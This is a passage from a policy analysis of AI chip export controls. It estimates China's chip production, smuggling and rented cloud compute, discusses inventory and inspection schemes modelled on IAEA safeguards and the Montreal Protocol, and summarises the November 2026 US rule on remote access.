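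A fixed limit eventually catches goods that nobody meant to control. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia launched in the same month as the first rule, scores about 5,300. When BIS stopped counting link speed, the card was over the limit, and Nvidia made a version for China that scores about 4,700. The new limit on remote access has the same problem. It equals 758 H100s or 222 B300s, and it will equal fewer chips as they get faster unless BIS raises it.

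### What China can make

Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950, has a TPP of about 8,000. The US limit of 4,800 therefore restricts some chips that are less powerful than Huawei's own. This seems to support Jensen Huang's claim that China can make such chips itself, but he leaves out how few it can make.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Measured by TPP, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's total would therefore be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which have the same TPP as H100s, would add two-thirds as much TPP as Huawei's output for the year.

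Other Chinese companies make AI chips. Cambricon alone aimed to make half a million in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. But these companies and Huawei compete for the same factories and memory, so China's total output is much less than the sum of all their targets.

Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC fits at most 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC. Larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect, and Huawei shrank the pieces in its Ascend 950 from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to get more working chips from each wafer. SMIC is also slower than TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with three for similar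 chips at TSMC.

SMIC has enough wafers for Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Huawei would need at most 20,000. High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit, as Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
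|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. On optimistic assumptions about new memory factories, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is still less than Nvidia makes now.

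These forecasts cover a secretive industry, and earlier ones have been wrong. CSIS projected 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 combined, but later estimates total about 1.3 million. TPP also doesn't measure software or networking. Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips in one system this year, which could partly make up for weak individual chips. But DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed, and went back to Nvidia chips.

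CSIS raises the more serious objection that national totals may not matter, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to keep up. The equivalent of 880,000 H100s would fill several of the 100,000-chip clusters that leading American developers were using in early 2025. But CSIS also expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, more than China could assemble from its present output.

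### Copies fall behind too

Rapid progress in chips makes a club's control list outdated, but it also reduces what a rival gains from copying. Pakistan built its enrichment programme on centrifuge designs taken from Urenco's project in the 1970s, and centrifuges of that kind could still make bomb material today. By contrast, a perfect copy of Nvidia's H100 would have matched the best chip in the world in 2022 but has only 29 per cent of the TPP of Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI calculates that the B300 is already nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027.

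A chip club can therefore achieve something without keeping its technology secret forever, as long as its members keep improving their own chips. But having older chips is a disadvantage only when competing with those members. Newer chips don't make a copied H100 any less useful to someone who wants to run an existing model for cyberattacks.

### A revision procedure for a chip club

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is the best model for updating the limit, because one reluctant government cannot block a change and members agree in advance to accept the result. The club should combine it with the Australia Group's annual meeting and permanent technical experts, and keep their work separate from disputes over the terms of sale. It would have to change the Montreal procedure in five ways.

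If the club gave six months' warning of a proposed limit and another six months before it took effect, buyers would spend at least a year, about half a chip generation, stockpiling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave this reason in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) for not delaying its 2022 rule by six months. Chinese firms stockpiled high-bandwidth memory in this way, gathering more than 10 million foreign stacks before the controls of December 2024. The club should apply a new limit at once and take comments afterwards, as BIS does with its interim rules. This is harder on honest exporters, who complained to BIS about confusion in 2022, so the club should at least let them deliver goods already in transit.

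The Montreal Protocol's fast procedure covers only substances already on the list. The equivalent for chips would let members change the performance limit of 4,800 quickly but require them to ratify any new measure, such as memory speed. The choice of measure failed twice in the US rules, so the fast procedure for chips has to cover new measures as well.

The Montreal Protocol's parties wanted to eliminate CFCs, so they used adjustments to tighten the limits. A chip club must also be able to raise its limit when ordinary products reach it or a rival sells better chips in quantity. I would keep the limit fixed between meetings and require a vote each year on whether to raise it. If members fail to agree, no faster chips are released from control, so governments that want more sales have a reason to attend. An automatic increase would encourage those governments to skip the meetings.

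Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol bind its parties because it is a treaty. An informal club would depend on each member to change its own rules, which can be slow even among allies. After the United States restricted exports of chip-making machines in October 2022, Japan's matching controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Members should pass laws in advance that let their ministers adopt a club decision within days.

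Any new chip designed for a restricted market should need a licence until the technical experts have examined it, whatever its score. This extends the condition that BIS attached to its January 2026 rule, but doesn't freeze the list of models. Under this requirement, the experts would have seen the H20's memory speed before any H20s shipped. They would have to work quickly, because a year-long review would amount to a ban.

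## Counting the chips already in use

An export limit applies only to future sales. A buyer keeps the chips that arrived before the limit took effect and any that arrive despite it. How much this weakens a supplier club depends on how long the good lasts and how quickly everyone else adds to their own stock.

### Old plutonium, old refrigerators and old weapons

Nuclear material decays very slowly. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has one of about 700 million years. The world has roughly 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium, much of it left over from the Cold War. Suppliers cannot shrink that stock by refusing exports. They need the owner's consent, as when Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium between 1993 and 2013 and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel.

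The Montreal Protocol counts a country's CFC consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so its limits don't cover gas already inside refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. Specialists call this gas the *bank*. The Protocol does not require owners to recover or destroy it, and insulating foam can go on releasing CFC-11 for decades. But banked gas also made the phase-out easier. Industrial countries stopped making halons at the end of 1993, and airlines still refill fire extinguishers with recycled halon.

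The Chemical Weapons Convention went furthest, because it required owners to destroy their weapons while inspectors watched. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. But supervised destruction only removes what the owner admits to having. Syria declared some 1,300 tonnes in 2013, yet investigators later concluded that its air force dropped sarin bombs in 2017.

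A supplier club for AI chips could hardly ask owners to destroy the chips they already have, since most owners are lawful businesses that paid a great deal for them. The club's main advantage over the nuclear suppliers is that old chips lose much of their economic value within a few years.

### The world's installed compute

Researchers usually measure the stock of chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, so a Google chip that is 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s. This unit does not account for memory or networking.

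*Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, put the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. Growth has probably slowed a little since. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. At 2.5-fold a year, the world would have about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

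These totals are less certain than they look, because few companies publish how many chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Nvidia and AMD sales from revenue and estimated prices, and combines analysts' estimates for Huawei. It gives a figure of about 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department had said 200,000. Chips also take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation, so sales figures overstate the compute available for use.

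Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Since 2022, 72 per cent of added compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself (Epoch AI's *AI chips*).

The estimates for China are roughly consistent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own production. The table divides that figure by origin and adds smuggled chips.

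| Origin of China's compute | H100-equivalents, to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Huawei chips made in 2024 and 2025 | 710,000 |
| Nvidia H20s | 220,000 |
| Other legal imports and Chinese chips (the remainder) | About 270,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (likely range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Total | About 1.9 million |

The total of 1.9 million is a little under a tenth of the world's stock, in line with the customs-based figure. This total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) describes this practice.

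### How long a chip lasts

Hardly any owners of AI chips publish failure rates. Some of the best public figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3.1. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted training 148 times, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory another 72 times. If each of these 220 faults had destroyed a chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would be lost each year, and just over 60 per cent would survive five years. The real loss rate is probably lower, since a chip can often be used again after a reset or repair.

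Owners more often retire chips because newer ones earn more from the same space and electricity. The large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years for accounting purposes, but the hardware can last longer. A Google executive said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully used. While chips are scarce, an owner has little reason to switch off an old one that still covers its running costs.

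Owners can also resell chips they retire. The stock tripled in 2025, so all the chips sold before that year amount to about 7 million H100-equivalents. If a tenth of them reached China second-hand, they would add as much compute as all smuggling up to the end of 2025, by the median estimate. A club should therefore make owners report when they resell or scrap chips, even chips that are several generations old.

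### A shrinking share of a growing total

If the world's stock of chips grows by a factor *g* each year and one holder gets no more, that holder has 1/*g*ⁿ of its former share after *n* years. If *g* is 2.5, a holder with 10 per cent of the world's compute has 4 per cent after one year and 0.64 per cent after three. Even chip failures of 9 per cent a year would lower the three-year figure only to 0.48 per cent.

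China would keep making chips after a complete cut-off. If a country has a share *s* of the stock and makes a share *a* of the chips added each year, then:

next year's share = *s*/*g* + *a*(1 − 1/*g*)

The last column of the table assumes that the country makes 3 per cent of the world's new compute, a little less than Huawei's 2026 output as a percentage of Nvidia's.

| Years after the cut-off | No new chips, stock grows 2.5 times a year | No new chips, stock grows 1.5 times a year | Makes 3 per cent of new compute, stock grows 2.5 times a year |
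|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 3.1% |

Most of the effect comes from how quickly other countries build. If an electricity shortage slowed their growth to a factor of 1.5 a year, the holder's old chips would matter for much longer. If a country makes its own chips, its share of the total eventually matches its share of new production, regardless of its original stock. Within about three years, China's position would depend mainly on its factories, so a club has good reason to prioritize controls on chip-making machines and high-bandwidth memory over chips already delivered.

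A country with aging chips can still do everything with them that it could do before. China's 1.9 million H100-equivalents could repeat the training of the largest Llama 3.1 model in about 16 hours, if anyone could connect them all, and most of them could do it again in 2030. Better algorithms will also get more out of the same chips. Having older chips or a smaller share of the world's supply is a handicap only in competition with others. With plutonium, a smaller share hardly matters at all, because a country with enough for ten bombs is no less dangerous when another country has enough for a thousand.

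### How inspectors account for plutonium

IAEA inspectors check a plant's records much as an auditor checks a warehouse. The operator declares its stock at the start of a period, everything that entered or left, and the stock at the end. Inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory, then calculate how much is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

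The answer is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors compare it with a *significant quantity*, roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

At a large plant, measurement errors alone can be bigger than that. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 3 per cent of what it had separated since 1977. By the IAEA's measure, that was enough for some 25 bombs. After further study the operator reduced the gap to 59 kilograms, and nobody found evidence of theft.

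A laboratory can also tell when somebody last purified a plutonium sample, because one isotope decays into americium at a known rate. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but the inspectors' samples pointed to several separations over three years. Inspectors can't reconstruct a chip's past use in this way, because calculations leave no lasting trace in the silicon.

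### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The Montreal Protocol's records consist mostly of what governments report about their own production and trade. By 2010 governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, but scientists could check those reports by measuring the gas in the atmosphere. It lasts there for about 50 years, so scientists can calculate how fast its concentration should fall if nobody is making more.

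In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012, and calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. The bank made the rise harder to interpret, because the gas might have come from old foam in demolished buildings. Montzka's team thought the rise was too large and sudden for that, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

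Scientists then used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up its inspections, and global emissions fell sharply in 2019. Scientists had found undeclared production by measuring the atmosphere, although they took about five years to notice and publish the evidence.

### What a chip inspector could check

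The IAEA's material balance works better for chips than for plutonium in one respect, because chips can be counted exactly and an inspector doesn't have to allow for measurement error. If the manufacturer records every serial number and 50 chips are missing, the inspector can identify which 50, and the owner has to account for them.

An inspector also needs to know that the chip in the rack is the one on the list. Nvidia builds a secret digital key into each of its recent data-centre chips, which gives much stronger proof of identity than a printed label. The inspector can send a chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against Nvidia's records.

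Nobody would have to test every chip. If a fraction *m* of the declared chips is missing and the inspector picks *k* of them at random, then:

chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

The club would have to choose its own "significant quantity", the number of missing chips that inspections must be able to detect, because physics does not set one. It could start with the US limit on remote access, which equals 758 H100s. If 758 chips were missing from a data centre meant to hold 100,000 H100s, an inspector who checked 394 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors would have to visit all of an owner's sites at the same time, so that the owner could not present the same chips twice.

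Checking what the chips have been computing is much harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and a determined owner could defeat them. Reliable meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then about four more years to spread widely. Ansari recommends aiming, as the IAEA does, for hardware that reveals tampering, because hardware that prevents all tampering is out of reach.

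Even a perfect count covers only the sites that owners declare. Inspectors cannot find undeclared sites by sampling the air, but satellite images and building permits can help. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses both, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Governments can also consult electricity records and intelligence.

Trade statistics can also hint at smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. As with CFC-11, two independent records disagreed. But customs offices often classify goods differently, so the gap is weaker evidence than an unexplained gas in the atmosphere.

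### How many chips reached China illegally

Three groups have estimated how many chips have been smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at around 140,000, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS (2025)). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI made the estimate in the table of China's compute above.

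| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's figure is the average of two estimates. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted and scales the total up for undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000. Both estimates rely on press reports and may count some of the same chips, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Averaging them also narrows the range as if their errors were unrelated.

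The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known allegations it lists total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If every allegation were true, the total smuggled would be about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2.8 million at a rate of 10 per cent.

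Two cases make up nearly 90% of that list. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025.

The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In the IAEA's terms, about 50,000 chips were unaccounted for. That doesn't prove they went to China, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none did.

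US officials have been looking into Megaspeed since 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected it with Singapore's police, according to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments (Department of Justice (2026)). The New York Times later reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law (Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*). The departments confirmed a criminal investigation on 17 November 2026 but announced no charges (Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). Seventeen months after the inspection, the public still does not know where the 50,000 chips are.

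The joint statement also counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. Some of the other cases are much smaller. One, involving a company called Hao Global, led to a plea deal covering 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China. But Tom's Hardware reports the recent arrest of a Californian man accused of smuggling more than $300 million of chips.

In October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant beside the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which the chips covered by known allegations alone provide about a quarter as much compute as China obtained by other means. Nvidia would be right if the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations mostly turned out to be false. Smuggled chips make up only about 3 per cent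 of the world's stock, but a club trying to limit China's compute has to compare them with China's total.

### Location reports and the Chip Security Act

If the missing Megaspeed chips had been reporting their location, investigators would have known early which ones had moved or stopped reporting. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to have a way to check where advanced chips are. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached a forbidden user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

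The bill leaves the method fairly open. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted regular audits at the buyer's site, certificates from American companies that control the chips, or signals exchanged with a trusted server. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in September 2026 that exchanging signals was the cheapest of these methods.

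The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, opposed the bill in March 2026, arguing that its requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But Nvidia already sells a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can show which country a chip is in, so the technical objection looks weak, at least for customers who cooperate.

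On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use the tool, Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. That is less than 2 per cent of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. A voluntary scheme also lets the seller decide which customers to monitor.

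Congress has moved slowly despite little open opposition. Members introduced the bill in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*). In July, Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the bill would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. It was in that version by November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his relationship with Megaspeed's former head. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the scandal had given the bill new momentum, though the White House had not endorsed it.

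On 3 December Congress was still considering the legislation. The head of a group that advocates stricter controls put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass as high as 65 per cent (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)).

The bill would help find diverted chips but not switch them off. Foster plans to propose a switch-off measure next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect. The bill applies when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it seems not to cover a chip that is already in a foreign data centre and stays there.

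Growth in the stock would reduce that gap. If every new chip could report its location and the stock kept growing 2.5 times a year, chips without the feature would make up 40 per cent of the stock after one year and less than 3 per cent after four. A club would need an opening inventory of the older chips. It could begin with the five companies that own most of them, then ask Nvidia and the other designers for the serial numbers of the chips they sold to everyone else. The club should do this before it announces any new restriction, while owners have little reason to hide what they have.

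## Controlling remote use through cloud services

An inventory shows where chips are, but the people using them may be in another country. A developer in Shanghai can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its program and data over the internet, and download the results. The chips never leave Malaysia, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

The data that crosses the border is easy to move. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 810 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive or download in 11 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. Its training text would take up roughly 60 terabytes and take about 14 hours to send at that speed. Customers with bulkier data can carry it by hand. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives.

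### Why a rule on shipments misses rented chips

Export law mostly covers goods, software and technical knowledge that one party transfers to another. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that providing "computational capacity" fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

BIS confirmed the licence rule for Chinese-headquartered companies in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring (2026), but the rule did not clearly cover rentals. If a Malaysian company bought chips and rented them to a Chinese company, the buyer was still Malaysian. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were among the top importers of advanced AI chips after the controls began, according to National Law Review. Some of those chips were probably smuggled onwards, but a Chinese company could apparently rent the rest legally.

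The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, points out that BIS could have acted sooner by attaching conditions on cloud services to its chip export licences. It suggests that officials held back because they did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

The Montreal Protocol and the Australia Group never had to control remote use, because nobody can use a refrigerant or a precursor at a distance. The Protocol's parties did have to consider goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that banning imports of such goods from countries outside the treaty was not feasible. An AI model trained on rented chips is likewise made with a controlled good but does not contain it.

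### Enrichment as a service

Nuclear trade offers a closer precedent. Most countries with power reactors have no enrichment plant, so their electricity companies pay a foreign plant to enrich uranium and receive the product without ever receiving the centrifuges. For each kilogram of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, the customer supplies about nine kilograms of natural uranium and pays for 5.3 separative work units, which cost about $570 at the average American price in 2025.

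Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created Urenco to enrich uranium under a treaty they signed at Almelo in 1970. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German electricity companies share the rest. Urenco has plants in all three countries and in New Mexico.

Suppliers preferred selling enrichment services to selling plants because a country with its own centrifuges can rearrange them to make weapons-grade uranium. A customer with only reactor fuel would still need a plant to enrich it further. Suppliers also had a commercial reason, since selling a plant may create a competitor, while selling enrichment can bring in revenue from the same customer for decades. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1978 guidelines asked members to show restraint in selling enrichment plants and to encourage multinational plants instead of national ones.

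France founded Eurodif, a multinational plant of this kind, in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. The partners paid for the plant, at Tricastin in southern France, and were entitled to shares of its output, while France kept control of the technology. Iran took over Sweden's 10 per cent share in 1975 and lent France $1 billion. After the 1979 revolution Iran stopped its payments, and when it later asked for enriched uranium, France refused. The two governments settled in 1991 and France returned the money with interest, but Iran never received any uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason to enrich at home.

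Offering a service is safer than offering a plant because the supplier can stop providing the service, but that also gives customers a reason to build their own plants. Chinese AI developers who rent Nvidia chips can likewise be cut off, which gives them a reason to invest in Huawei's chips.

The uranium enrichment precedent is weaker on oversight. Urenco sets the enrichment level itself, so a customer that orders 4 per cent uranium cannot secretly obtain 90 per cent, whereas a cloud company lets the customer choose what its chips compute. Selling answers from a trained AI model is closer to Urenco's business, because the developer decides what the model will do and can refuse a request.

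### How much compute Chinese companies rent

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the same research, gives the underlying amounts. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives a lower share, and its earlier *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the April total in the table.

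| Estimate | Rented compute, H100-equivalents | China's total, including rented | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | More than 900,000 | 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) | More than a third |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 6 million (implied) | About a fifth |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22 per cent, reported as a quarter |
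| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32 per cent, reported as a third |

ChinaTalk had changed its method by November and its estimate of the total had doubled, so the lower share it reported does not mean that Chinese companies were renting less. Cloud companies seldom say who their customers are, so every figure for rented compute involves a good deal of guesswork. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 per cent to China's compute, though nobody has measured the actual amount.

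Even a lower estimate of a million H100-equivalents is more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Rented chips also tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they matter more for training. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the compute that Chinese developers can use for their most advanced models. Carnegie believes that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained theirs mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

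A trained model may reveal which chips were used to develop it. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded from studying recent models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are barred from export to China. Even if he is right, his analysis cannot show whether a developer rented the chips or bought them from smugglers.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

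The new US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies more compute than the limit allows. Being aware that this is highly probable counts as knowing. The covered companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Commercial recommender systems are exempt if the supplier reports them.

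Companies that later hold the chips can also need a licence, even if they did not help import them. WilmerHale notes that American companies get no exemption for data centres they run abroad. A customer also cannot avoid the rule by using a middleman. Holland & Knight quotes a BIS explanation that covers a company from outside China that rents chips to train models for a Chinese company or to provide models to one.

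**The limit.** The limit is 12 million TPP, added up across the chips. An H100 scores 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s without a licence. Press reports usually round this to 750. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330, presumably for Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000. Nvidia sells B200s in racks of 72, so five racks exceed the limit.

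The limit applies only to compute available to covered companies, whatever the size of the data centre. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 757 of them to Chinese companies and the rest to anyone else. The limit seems to apply to all covered customers combined, so ten Chinese companies renting 100 chips each would exceed it. TPP measures speed, so renting 758 chips for an afternoon appears to count the same as renting them for a year.

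Because linked data centres are counted together, the law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators that have several to consider separating the compute they provide to covered companies from the rest of their compute.

A chip seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows the sale needs a licence, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. This prevents a seller from avoiding the rule by not asking.

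According to National Law Review, suppliers that deliver chips without a licence must warn recipients that they will need authorisation if they later give Chinese companies more than the limit. The restriction still applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made server, although American rules often ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". BIS will decide each case individually but has not said how. Legal 500 adds that it is unclear what happens if a data centre's application is still pending or has been refused when the 90 days run out.

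BIS will consider how well the five countries added to the licence list (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) enforce their own export controls and cooperate with American investigators. The United Arab Emirates gets better terms, since BIS presumes approval for most applications and has cleared some recipients in advance. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia had announced days earlier that its data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

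BIS also says that part of this restriction has applied since 2023 because the older licence rule already covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the compute. It says companies that broke that rule should now report themselves. Many companies had understood the rule differently, and Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's claims about past data-centre deals "contestable". Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators to get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A test based on half the compute would let a data centre with 100,000 H100s rent 50,000 of them to Chinese companies, while the new limit would let it rent 757.

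### Doubts about authority and enforcement

BIS's legal authority to control remote access is uncertain. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale observes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The agency then issued the rule without the new law. Members of a chip club should first settle whether their own laws allow such controls, because an export law written for goods may not cover a rental contract.

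BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale sees this as a sign that government agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule, which they now have to enforce.

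VOA reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A week after the rule appeared, President Trump persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, and ChinaTalk now doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect China's interests. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule. Holland & Knight's account, dated 1 December, mentions no amendments.

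### Is renting safer than selling?

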